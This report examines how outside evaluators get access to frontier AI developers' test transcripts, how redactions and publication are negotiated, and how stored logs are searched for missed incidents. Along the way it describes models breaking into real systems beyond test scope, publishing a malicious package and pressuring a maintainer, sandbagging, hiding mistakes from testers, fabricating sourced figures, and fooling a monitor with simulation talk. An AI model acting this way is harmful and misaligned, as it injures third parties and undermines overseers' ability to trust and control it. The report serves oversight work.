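At the next level, the developer shows evaluators excerpts it has selected. When METR (2025) reviewed a report by Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its models, it worked from drafts and obtained further non-public evidence in writing and in conversation. It found that Anthropic's redactions were justified on balance and that the public version marked them accurately. But a review of redactions covers only what the developer wrote down and then removed. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report summarized the results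 of internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey without publishing the underlying evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* states that it did not consider whether omitting that evidence was appropriate.

An evaluator who sees one web-shop transcript can check that the developer quoted it fairly. The other 399 may contain something worse.

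An evaluator who can read full transcripts on the developer's premises chooses what to read and can count the escapes, but still has to establish that the set is complete. Reuters reported in October 2026 that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, received a fuller set of OpenAI's transcripts of the Hugging Face attack only after pointing out gaps in the first. Transcripts alone don't show whether the agent would do the same thing again.

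Evaluators get the most access when they can query the developer's systems directly. They can then search for incidents nobody has told them about, restart a model partway through a stored transcript, and compare the transcripts with server records that should match them. They still can't find anything the developer deleted, never recorded, or keeps in a system they can't enter.

Even preparing for this kind of access can help a developer find incidents. Anthropic discovered its January 2026 incident in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR. Its earlier search had missed the incident.

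### What METR wants for incident investigations

METR published a proposal on 28 July 2026 for how independent researchers could investigate an AI agent's misbehaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent misbehavior* lists the access that METR considers necessary:

- the ability to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations
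- complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct the incident
- interviews with staff
- the ability to run AI classifiers over the training data, for example to count how often similar incidents occurred during training

For the most thorough investigations, METR would add ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data and study how the model's behaviour changes.

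Each item provides information the others can't. Transcripts show what the agent did and which safeguards were active. Only new runs can show whether it would have gone further under different circumstances, and only the training records can show whether a particular stage of training rewarded the behaviour. Staff can explain why a safeguard was off. METR acknowledges a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests a narrower one could give the public the basic facts sooner. It would like independent researchers to lead these investigations or at least review them in depth.

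Guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives developers more discretion. It says they may bring in assessors at whatever times and depths are most likely to produce useful results. METR would let the questions about an incident determine the access, which makes it harder for a company to keep the investigation away from an awkward subject. The Forum also distinguishes assessments that check how a developer carried out its tests from those that apply independent methods. Checking a developer's tests requires its records, while an independent test mostly needs only the model.

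OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations*, published in May 2026, offers recommendations that the company hopes will inform emerging standards. The White House accord that AI companies signed in September calls for independent evaluation but, as Reuters points out, doesn't say how to conduct it. Neither document is a binding standard. In November, OpenAI still described the norms for evaluators working inside companies as "yet to be standardized". For now, each company and evaluator negotiate their own terms.

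### The pilot inside OpenAI

In an embedded evaluation, outsiders work inside the company and use some of its internal systems. METR and Redwood tried this at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026, when they reviewed the system that monitors the company's internal agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each organisation sent one researcher, who had access to internal code, documentation and some of the technical staff. Both worked under escort on OpenAI devices that "never left the premises".

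OpenAI received a 61-page report. METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary and gave OpenAI the right to redact sensitive information from it. They could not independently disclose the redactions, although they could in some previous evaluations. They said they expected more transparency in future.

Under these terms, OpenAI's engineers received a detailed list of problems to fix, but the public learned very little. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards. The evaluators said they had not verified this, so readers of the summary have to take OpenAI's word for it. Readers also can't tell whether OpenAI removed anything, or whether any missing passage would have helped an attacker or merely embarrassed the company.

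### The dispute over publication

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But two people told Reuters that as recently as 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what embedded evaluators could publish. Reuters also saw an existing contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

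Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had already worked with controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. OpenAI did not say who decides what is confidential, and its description doesn't fit every recent case. Its communications and legal team had required review and approval of METR's whole post on GPT-5.6 Sol in June, and the evaluators in the summer pilot could not disclose redactions independently.

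The developers have good reasons for some control. An embedded evaluator may learn how a company trains its models and later work for a competitor. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that some safety information could help malicious actors. An evaluator that holds secrets from several companies would also be an attractive target for hackers. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and, in a separate incident, had systematically probed its infrastructure, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

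One of Reuters' sources said the measures under discussion included having employees observe the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. Barring individuals from doing so would address the risk of leaks with few drawbacks, but barring whole organisations would prevent comparisons like METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to internal models. METR later signed an agreement with OpenAI, a month after announcing its work inside Anthropic, so neither company seems to have insisted on a bar for whole organisations. Observers are a problem in interviews, because an employee is less likely to criticise a safety decision in front of a colleague who may report the conversation.

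The evaluators' main concern is that the company controls their access. It chooses the reviewers and can decline to invite them back. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know, explicitly or implicitly, that their privileged access "comes at a cost". A company can also release the evidence that supports its case and call the rest a trade secret. Reuters notes that the details of how a company trained a model may indeed be commercially valuable, as well as necessary for judging its risk.

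More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter calling for evaluators to control their findings, have broad access and be protected from retaliation. The letter also argues that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the company, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic's first choice, Faculty, would not meet that condition, because its owner, the consultancy Accenture, already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. Anthropic will also pay for the evaluation directly.

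### Anthropic's terms for METR

Anthropic's agreement with METR covers four incidents in 2026 in which Anthropic's models gained unauthorized access to real systems. The initial term is eight weeks, which both sides can agree to extend, and Anthropic says it intends to give METR as long as METR considers necessary. METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. Both terms are valuable because an investigator limited to the known incidents couldn't check whether there were others.

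Anthropic announced broader access for METR on 15 October. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk-assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly question those redactions without revealing what they cover. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic is encouraging staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment.

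Press accounts differ on whether METR is barred from seeing some information or only from publishing it. NDTV reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits to METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describes similar categories as grounds for redacting what METR publishes. If METR can see a model's architecture, it can check a claim that depends on it and tell the public whether the claim holds, without publishing the architecture; otherwise it has to rely on what Anthropic says.

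Anthropic is creating three tiers of access for outside evaluators, and METR is the only one in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. One of them is SecureBio, a non-profit that is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier will see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public. A report that needs the company's approval is weak evidence in the company's favour, though a probationary period is understandable for firms new to the work.

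### OpenAI's terms in November

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research (which tests models for deception) and Goodfire (which studies models' internal workings). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi quotes the terms at length and argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

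METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. It can query checkpoints from the run and read training and evaluation transcripts and records of flagged behaviour. It sets its own priorities within those limits. OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is narrower than METR proposed. With direct access to the run's logs, METR may find problems that OpenAI missed, but it can't conclude anything about the company's other runs.

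Six Apollo researchers will be embedded at OpenAI for four months. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, they will see information only about agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI will choose which employees they can speak to, although Apollo can suggest candidates. OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical feasibility, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable.

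Apollo also faces an unusual restriction on interviews. It can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from a report based on one employee's misunderstanding, but it may also keep the public from learning of something true that the logs don't record. Employees may be cautious anyway. Thezvi reports that OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers who were closely involved with METR's report on Hugging Face, ostensibly for inappropriately sharing information in an outside collaboration.

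Transluce's assessment lasts six weeks, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A further assessment of about eight weeks, planned for early 2027, would cover how OpenAI uses test results to decide whether to release a model. None of the four current assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments, which thezvi considers the primary job of an embedded evaluator.

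### Whether disclosing redactions is enough

One compromise lets the developer remove confidential material and lets the evaluator say whether any of it mattered to the conclusions. METR and Redwood did this in their report on the Hugging Face attack, stating that, except where noted, "OpenAI redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions" (quoted in noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*).

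This reveals none of the developer's secrets and gives readers useful information, provided the evaluator was free to write the opposite. METR showed that it can do so in its November report on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR's warning that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that "most informed our conclusions about risk". METR estimates that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might slow this down, so outsiders can't judge for themselves how long the acceleration is likely to last, though the warning shows them how far they are relying on METR's judgement.

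Even a clean statement covers only what the evaluator saw, so it can't rule out that the developer withheld a transcript from the start. It also depends on what the evaluator was trying to find out. METR might consider a server's address unimportant to its conclusions about a model's motives, while the server's owner would badly want to know it. Evaluators may also soften a report before the developer asks them to. METR and Redwood acknowledged that their wish not to deter companies from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents influenced their drafting and redaction decisions.

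Evaluators could strengthen the compromise by marking each redaction and giving its length and reason. California already requires developers to describe and justify redactions in their own safety documents, and the same rule would suit outside reports. The evaluator could also publish a hash of the unredacted version, so that a court that later obtains it can check that it hasn't been altered. For the most sensitive material, a government institute could read the full version and say publicly whether the redactions were reasonable.

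### Who keeps the logs when an outsider runs the test

Whoever operates the harness usually has the fullest log, even if someone else designed the test. An outside contractor built the cybersecurity evaluations behind all four of Anthropic's incidents, but Anthropic ran them and had the logs, so it could search about 141,000 transcripts for signs of internet access without asking the contractor.

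If the contractor runs the test through the developer's programming interface, the records are split between them. The contractor has the tasks, tool results and grades. The developer may have the model's inputs and outputs, including reasoning that it hides from the contractor, but it has no direct record of what happened in the contractor's sandbox. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two outside testing partners had identified incidents in which models went beyond the intended boundaries of a test. Investigators may need both sets of records to fully reconstruct such incidents.

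Outside evaluators hold sensitive archives. METR (2026) treats transcripts from public models as less sensitive, and puts results from private models and anything containing hidden chains of thought behind information barriers. It applies the same controls to what companies tell it about their training methods, release dates and internal incidents.

Less is public about government institutes. AISI reported an incident from its own testing of Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic says it plans to assess those transcripts too. Anthropic can evidently get access to them, but it is unclear whether AISI shared its log or Anthropic already had a copy. The White House has discussed a framework for testing frontier models' cybersecurity risks with OpenAI and Anthropic, but Semafor reports that the White House doesn't plan to publish the details. Unless that changes, the public won't know whether the framework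 specifies who keeps the transcripts or for how long.

Evaluators in an embedded evaluation may leave without the evidence. In the OpenAI pilot, the devices stayed on the premises. If somebody disputes the findings in 2028, the evaluators may have only their report, and the company they examined would hold any raw records that still exist.

The American and European retention rules apply mainly to developers and their representatives, so how long a contractor keeps its logs depends largely on its contract. The contract should name one party to keep the full log for at least five years and give the other party a hash of it. Under a non-logging guarantee, the evaluator has to keep the log, and it should store a second encrypted copy elsewhere. An embedded evaluator can't remove the files, so its contract should require the developer to preserve everything the evaluator consulted and let the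 evaluator consult it again if anyone challenges the report.

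## Which logs are published and which are withheld

Most people have no contract with a developer, so they know only what someone chooses to publish about a model's tests. Scores are easy to find, but transcripts are scarcer, especially those that show a frontier model doing something dangerous.

### What anyone can read now

The most accessible logs come from benchmark leaderboards. Kirgis and colleagues report that three leaderboards have begun releasing logs alongside scores: SWE-bench and SWE-bench Pro, which test agents on fixing software, and Terminal-Bench, which tests them at a command line. The researchers read hundreds of public logs, including some from Princeton University's Holistic Agent Leaderboard, to compile their list of ways scores mislead.

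Leaderboards can often publish their logs safely. SWE-bench's tasks come from public software projects, and the correct fixes are public too, so publishing a log reveals little that isn't already online. Logs from tests of dangerous capabilities are harder to publish safely, and the operators of those tests publish much less.

The outcomes and task lengths that METR publishes for its time horizons don't show how an agent passed a task.

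AISI has published part of the record of an incident in its own testing. In nine of 43 runs of a cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the test's intended scope and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI issued an incident report in August. It also released some of the prompts, which OpenAI and Anthropic had not done for their own incidents, as Schneier on Security's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026) notes. Some critics argued that a model told to hack into systems will naturally do so, and nobody can assess that argument without knowing what the prompts said.

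In October, UK AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis of these runs. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. AISI states that the incident caused no real-world harm, while Anthropic writes that the model's actions "impacted real people and organizations". Both statements can be true, but readers can't tell from the two descriptions alone how much pressure the maintainer faced.

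After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI published a technical report. It also let investigators from METR and Redwood read about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning, according to METR (2026). The public could not read those transcripts.

### Anthropic's release of the Mythos 5 transcript

In September 2026, Anthropic released the transcript of a run in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public site from which programmers install most Python software. The run was part of a cybersecurity test that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet. Anthropic published the transcript, which covers almost 1,900 actions, on GitHub and as a PDF. According to Inc. Russia, the PDF is 1,022 pages long and includes the model's reasoning.

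Anthropic said it released the transcript to let others build on its analysis, and people soon used the transcript. The data analyst Colin Fraser pointed out how much of it concerns CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots. They take up about 150 pages, far more than the model's work on the attack itself.

The release also lets people check a claim that Anthropic had already revised once. In its July summary, the company called its incidents closer to operational failures and wrote that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. By September, it had concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards that belief, and it conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own statements. Readers had no evidence against which to check the July explanation, but they can now read the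 relevant passages and form their own view of Mythos 5's behaviour.

Anthropic's four incidents comprised seven runs. It released the transcript of one, the run that worried it most. It rated the behaviour of two other models as less concerning, but outsiders have no transcripts from those models to check the ratings against.

Anthropic wrote that an internal research model had broken into several neighbouring systems. The claim was corrected on 10 September, because the model had tried several systems but got into only one. An outsider could not have caught this mistake because Anthropic had not released that model's transcript.

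Even for Mythos 5, the transcript is enough to repeat only some of Anthropic's checks. Anyone can use it to count how often the model called the internet a simulation, but repeating the experiments in which Anthropic restarted the model partway through the run would also require access to Mythos 5 with its cybersecurity safeguards off.

### Contamination and test recognition

The most common argument for withholding transcripts is that publishing them can contaminate the evaluation. A model already exposed to the web-shop transcript may start the task with information about the backup archive.

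There is good evidence that agents exploit available answers. Kirgis and colleagues cite web-browsing agents that went to a benchmark's own dataset on Hugging Face. Anthropic found something related when it used classifiers to search Mythos 5's training for biased reasoning. The classifiers flagged between 1.7% and 3.4% of training episodes, depending on the stage, and 15.5% of the flagged episodes involved guessing what was in the answer key. In one, the model worked out that the answer was 7 but submitted 6 because it expected 6 to be in the key, and a model with that habit would benefit from having seen the key.

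Both findings show that leaked answers can spoil a test, but neither involved a published log, so they don't establish that logs are a common source of leaks. Withholding the transcripts achieves little when the questions and answers are already public.

One remedy is for the publisher to put a long random marker string, often called a canary, in every file. Developers can then search for the string and exclude those files from training data. The string also lets people check a model after training, because a model that can complete it has almost certainly trained on a file containing it. But filtering works only if developers search for the string, and it misses passages quoted without it. The string also doesn't stop an agent from finding the file on the web during a test.

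A publisher can instead encrypt the archive and post the password next to it. Web crawlers that gather training data will collect only unreadable text, but a person can open the file in a minute. This stops working once somebody posts a decrypted copy. It also doesn't stop a capable AI agent, which can read the password as easily as a person can.

Withholding logs until a test is retired is the most reliable protection, because releasing them can no longer compromise the test. But the public may not get the transcripts until the model has been in use for years. Evaluators should therefore set a latest release date, or the logs of a popular test could stay secret indefinitely.

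Published transcripts could also teach models what tests look like, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites Anthropic's finding that, in about 29% of transcripts, Claude Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test. Kirgis and colleagues quote reasoning in which OpenAI's o3 expected a penalty for doing too well on physics questions and decided to answer some incorrectly.

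Recognising that a situation is fake can make a model behave worse as well as better. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, the model took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. In all of those runs, it had treated some part of the situation as fake.

Withholding logs won't stop models from recognising tests, because they already do. Anthropic suspects that its models are quick to assume they are in a simulation because so many of their training environments are simulations. Still, publishing the Mythos 5 transcript probably adds a specific risk. Anthropic now tests models before release on a misconfigured capture-the-flag task that they can't solve within its scope, and a model trained on the transcript might recognise the set-up. Markers and encryption reduce this risk. Delaying publication until the test is retired helps less, because later tests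 will probably resemble it. Evaluators can change the company names, network layout and wording, but they can't easily disguise the basic situation.

### Dangerous content and private data

Some people seek the kind of dangerous help that transcripts of helpful-only models may contain. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* mentions Anthropic's report that it had shut down several potential efforts by scientists to use Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons.

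There is also evidence that written attack methods get reused. Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* reports that OpenAI's agents used an internal software repository as a message board and shared exploits there, which eventually led to the Hugging Face attack. Other AI agents read those exploits, and both agents and human attackers could read a published one.

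Delaying publication works well for cybersecurity transcripts. Once the software's maker has fixed a flaw and users have installed the fix, a transcript that exploits it is mostly of historical interest. A developer also doesn't have to treat every offensive transcript as too dangerous to publish. In the Mythos 5 transcript, for example, the central trick was registering an unclaimed package name, a technique attackers had long known.

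No such fix exists for a biological weapon, so a developer has to redact the dangerous steps or restrict who can read them. Anthropic says it redacted text from its risk report on Mythos Preview where the text would increase the risk of misuse or reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit. In an earlier version of the report, Anthropic also says it asks internal and external reviewers to comment on whether the redactions are appropriate.

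Each redaction should be labelled to show whether it withholds information that could help someone make a weapon or protects a company's business, because readers will readily accept the first reason but have good reason to question the second. An expert may be able to work out a missing step from the steps before and after it, so someone with the relevant expertise has to do the redacting. For a few transcripts, the safest choice is to publish only a description.

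A more ordinary problem is that transcripts can contain personal data and passwords, as the incidents show. Mythos 5 obtained a security company's credentials and used them to enter its live database. Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded user data in bulk from a real company that it had mistaken for its fictional target. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed in September, a model looking up earnings figures in a California county found an exposed access key and used it without permission. If a developer leaves a working key in a published transcript, other agents may use it too.

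The remedy is redaction, as with stored transcripts. Software can find keys that have a standard format. It is less reliable with a password in the middle of a sentence, or with a person whom readers could identify from context. A careful developer will want somebody to read the whole file before releasing it. At two minutes a page, a transcript the length of Mythos 5's takes

1,022 × 2 minutes ≈ 34 hours.

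That is a small amount of time to spend on understanding a serious incident. For 400 transcripts of the same length, it would be about 13,600 hours, or almost seven years of full-time work. This workload is a reasonable argument against publishing everything at once, but it doesn't justify withholding the few transcripts that matter most.

### Reasoning text that rivals could train on

Developers are especially protective of the chain of thought. When Anthropic tested several OpenAI models in 2025, as part of an exchange of results between the two companies, it couldn't run the evaluations that depend on a model's private reasoning.

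The commercial worry about releasing logs is distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Reasoning is valuable for this well-established technique because it shows the steps as well as the answer. But distillation generally takes many examples on varied subjects, so a rival would learn very little from one transcript of a model struggling with CAPTCHAs. The risk of distillation is therefore a strong reason to withhold whole archives but a weak reason to withhold the record of a single incident.

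Withholding the reasoning also harms safety. Anthropic ran one of its monitors, a language model that looks for dangerous behaviour, over the Mythos 5 transcript. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions with the reasoning included and about 50% without it, because the talk of a simulation in the reasoning led it to classify the actions as harmless. Other developers can test their own monitors for this weakness only because Anthropic published the reasoning.

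For large collections, registered access is a reasonable compromise. Researchers give their names, explain their purpose and agree not to republish the text or train models on it. The main weakness is enforcement, since a developer will struggle to prove that a rival trained a model on its archive. The developer could also use the register to turn away critics, so an independent body should decide who gets access.

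Companies sometimes cite commercial reasons for withholding details that seem harmless. METR describes each of the Hugging Face transcripts as "extremely long" and adds in a footnote that OpenAI redacted some figures to protect its intellectual property. Readers know that figures are missing and why, but they cannot judge whether those figures would have helped a competitor.

### One release decision

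Suppose the developer of the web-shop evaluation has just released the tested model and must decide what to do with the evaluation's 400 transcripts, ten for each of 40 tasks. It plans to reuse 30 tasks and retire the other ten, including the web-shop task, which the forgotten archive made too easy. In one of the three failed web-shop runs, the agent got onto the internet and broke into a real shop, so the transcript contains part of a customer list and an administrator's password.

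The developer can publish the outcome of all 400 runs immediately, identifying each task only by a number to keep its content secret.

The retired tasks account for 100 transcripts. The developer no longer needs to protect their answers, but it may still worry about distillation and about teaching later models to recognise tests. It could put 99 of the transcripts, without the reasoning, in an encrypted archive with a marker in every file, and let registered researchers read the full versions. Before publishing, it should check the transcripts for working attacks on real software and withhold any passage that shows how to exploit an unfixed flaw.

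The break-in transcript should include the agent's reasoning, because people will want to know why it attacked a real company. Before publishing, the developer tells the shop, waits for it to replace the password and agrees with it on what to remove. The published version replaces the customer list with a note such as "212 lines of customer names and addresses, removed for privacy".

The other 300 transcripts belong to tasks still in use. A random sample of 20 sounds like a modest release, but it would spoil about half of those tasks. Each task has ten transcripts, and the chance that none of them is in the sample is

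280/300 × 279/299 × … × 271/291 ≈ 0.50.

The sample of 20 transcripts would expose 15 of the 30 tasks on average. If the developer instead picks two tasks at random and publishes all ten transcripts of each, the public still gets 20 transcripts, but only two tasks are exposed.

The drawback depends on where any undiscovered problems are. Suppose the agent also left its sandbox in four of the 300 runs and nobody noticed. If those runs were on four different tasks, both methods have about a 25% chance of including at least one of them. If all four were on the same task, the chance is still 24% for the sample of individual transcripts but 7% for the sample of two whole tasks. An auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement can read transcripts without spoiling any tasks, so it makes sense to publish whole tasks and let the auditor sample individual transcripts from the rest.

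The developer can publish the remaining transcripts as their tasks are retired, with a final deadline of, say, three years after the test. If it publishes the root of a hash tree of the transcripts now, readers can later check that it hasn't edited them. But if the model is dangerous, most of the damage could happen before the transcripts come out, which is a good reason to give independent evaluators access to the full set from the beginning.

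### OpenAI's misalignment reports

OpenAI adopted its framework for publishing incidents after outsiders discovered one it had not disclosed. On 4 September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. They had rebuilt deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not made the episode public and promised a framework within weeks, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

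Later that month, OpenAI released the framework, a system of "misalignment reports", along with accounts of six incidents. Engadget reports that OpenAI had been publishing such disclosures less often than it wanted and expects the framework to speed them up. The model that used the exposed access key then invented the earnings figures it couldn't find and presented them as coming from a legitimate source. On many occasions during its training, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote instructions for its future iterations on how to hide mistakes or unusual behaviour from testers.

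In another case, an agent had to name lakes larger than five million square metres and support its answer with a web page. It found the right lakes but had no suitable page, so it uploaded its answer to the internet and cited that. A reader who has only a written account can't tell whether the instructions forbade publishing anything, whether the agent regarded the upload as a trick in its reasoning, or how many other runs ended the same way. For Sol's hidden instructions, a reader would need to know what the notes said and whether a later version of the model read and followed them.

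Readers also can't tell from the six accounts what an unpublished one would have contained. The wiki episode was an exception because the agents posted on someone else's website, where outsiders could find the posts. Outsiders have no similar record to search when an incident takes place entirely inside OpenAI's systems.

OpenAI argued when it announced the framework that decisions about AI development need "evidence that people outside the companies building frontier models can examine for themselves". A summary alone doesn't meet that standard. In each report, OpenAI should state how many runs it searched and how many showed the behaviour, and include the transcript, from the instructions to the final action. The lakes incident would be a good place to start, because a list of lakes contains nothing hazardous or private.

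Attaching transcripts would slow the reports down, and speed matters when other companies may be running the same risk. It makes sense for a developer to publish a short account within days, marked as provisional, and release the transcript after checking it. Anthropic's July summary was useful despite its faulty explanation, because people learned from it that the incidents had happened. The company then corrected the explanation and released its most important transcript about six weeks later.

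### The US government's secret tests

The American government publishes less about its tests of frontier models than developers publish about theirs. President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 that asks developers to voluntarily give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The White House finalized a framework for the reviews by the start of August but has kept it confidential. CBS News reports that neither the government nor the developers have to release the results or even confirm that a developer took part.

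The public therefore depends on what companies choose to disclose. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted GPT-6 Astra for review and called the process "productive". Outsiders cannot tell from this statement what the reviewers tested, what they found, or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result.

Some of this secrecy is justified. Publishing the test questions would contaminate them, and detailed results on cyberattacks could help attackers. Neither reason justifies withholding the rest of the framework. The government could publish the categories of risk it tests, the standard models must meet, who keeps the records, and which companies took part, without revealing any questions. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, has urged the White House to release the framework, arguing in part that people have a right to know how the government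 interprets the law.

Protect Democracy, a non-profit, tried to obtain the US government's AI evaluation framework through a freedom-of-information request and a lawsuit. The government produced 132 pages in September. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found nearly everything of interest redacted. He learned little from the pages except that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions. The group's lead counsel told him that it would continue the lawsuit and expected to agree soon on a schedule for further records.

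## Searching and replaying stored transcripts to find missed incidents

A developer can publish or share the record of an incident only if it knows the incident happened. Anthropic had the transcripts of its models' 2026 break-ins from the day each one took place, but nobody recognised any of the break-ins until late July. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that, until then, the company monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts.

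### The July search

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching its own records for similar cases. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company found transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet, and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that same day. By 24 July it had identified three incidents, and it published its account on 30 July. It reached two of the three affected organisations before publishing, and neither had noticed the break-in.

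The search covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. Six of them, or about one in 23,500, involved an attack on a real organisation. All six came from capture-the-flag exercises built by Irregular, an outside evaluation company. The instructions didn't specify which systems were in scope. They also stated that Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access.

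Four of the six runs involved Claude Opus 4.7. It failed to break into its fictional target, found a real company with a nearly identical name and attacked that instead. In the run Anthropic studied most closely, it downloaded all the users' email addresses and deleted an account.

Claude Mythos 5 read in a document that staff at its fictional target would install a certain Python package, but no package with that name existed. The model published a malicious package under the name on PyPI. PyPI removed it within an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security vendors that scan new packages. One vendor's scanner leaked credentials, which Mythos 5 used to enter that vendor's live database.

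An internal research model made the remaining attack. The test environment automatically shut down the model's target after 24 hours, so the model looked for it elsewhere. It scanned roughly 9,000 other targets, broke into one company's application, and stopped when it recognised the company as real.

### The January incident and the wider scan

The July search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. This set included the January incident, which came to light in August. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes the miss to Anthropic's use of agentic search, in which an AI agent searches the transcripts. Anthropic had chosen this method because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly.

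The model was an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6. It had accidentally cut off its own target by giving it the same network address as another machine, which made the task impossible. It recognised this and tried to end the run, but a fault in Anthropic's harness stopped the command from working. It tried to stop seven more times. Between these attempts, it found a way onto the internet, got into a stranger's machine, used a password it found there to gain administrator access, and read one person's personal information. The run ended when the model used up its token budget.

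A better reader would still have missed any incidents in transcripts that the search never selected. Before searching, a developer should list every run using an independent source, such as billing records for the servers that ran the model, and afterwards check that the search covered each one.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many as in July. These included all transcripts from its Frontier Red Team (the group that tests for dangerous capabilities), as well as many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, sub-agent logs, and transcripts from reinforcement learning. An initial filter flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public network addresses and web addresses, and Claude reviewed them. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

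### What a two-stage search can miss

Using a cheap filter before an expensive reader is a sensible way to search a large archive. Here it cut the number of transcripts that Claude had to review by a factor of 52. But the search finds an incident only if the filter flags the transcript and the reader then recognises what it shows:

share of incidents caught = share the filter flags × share of flagged incidents the reader recognises

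Suppose an archive contains 100 incidents. The filter flags 90 of them and the reader recognises 80% of those, so the search catches

0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72, or 72 incidents.

Of the 28 transcripts it misses, the filter passed over 10 and the reader dismissed 18. Even a perfect reader would raise the total found only to 90.

Both kinds of miss are plausible in Anthropic's scan. A harness that shortens long command output, as Inspect does, might cut the only web address in a transcript, leaving the filter nothing to detect. Claude might also accept a model's claim that everything around it is simulated. One of Anthropic's monitors made this mistake with the Mythos 5 transcript when it could read the model's reasoning.

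Anthropic published no catch rate for either stage. Finding the four known incidents again is reassuring but weak evidence, because a search that catches only 47% of incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). Anthropic also knew what those four looked like when it designed the scan.

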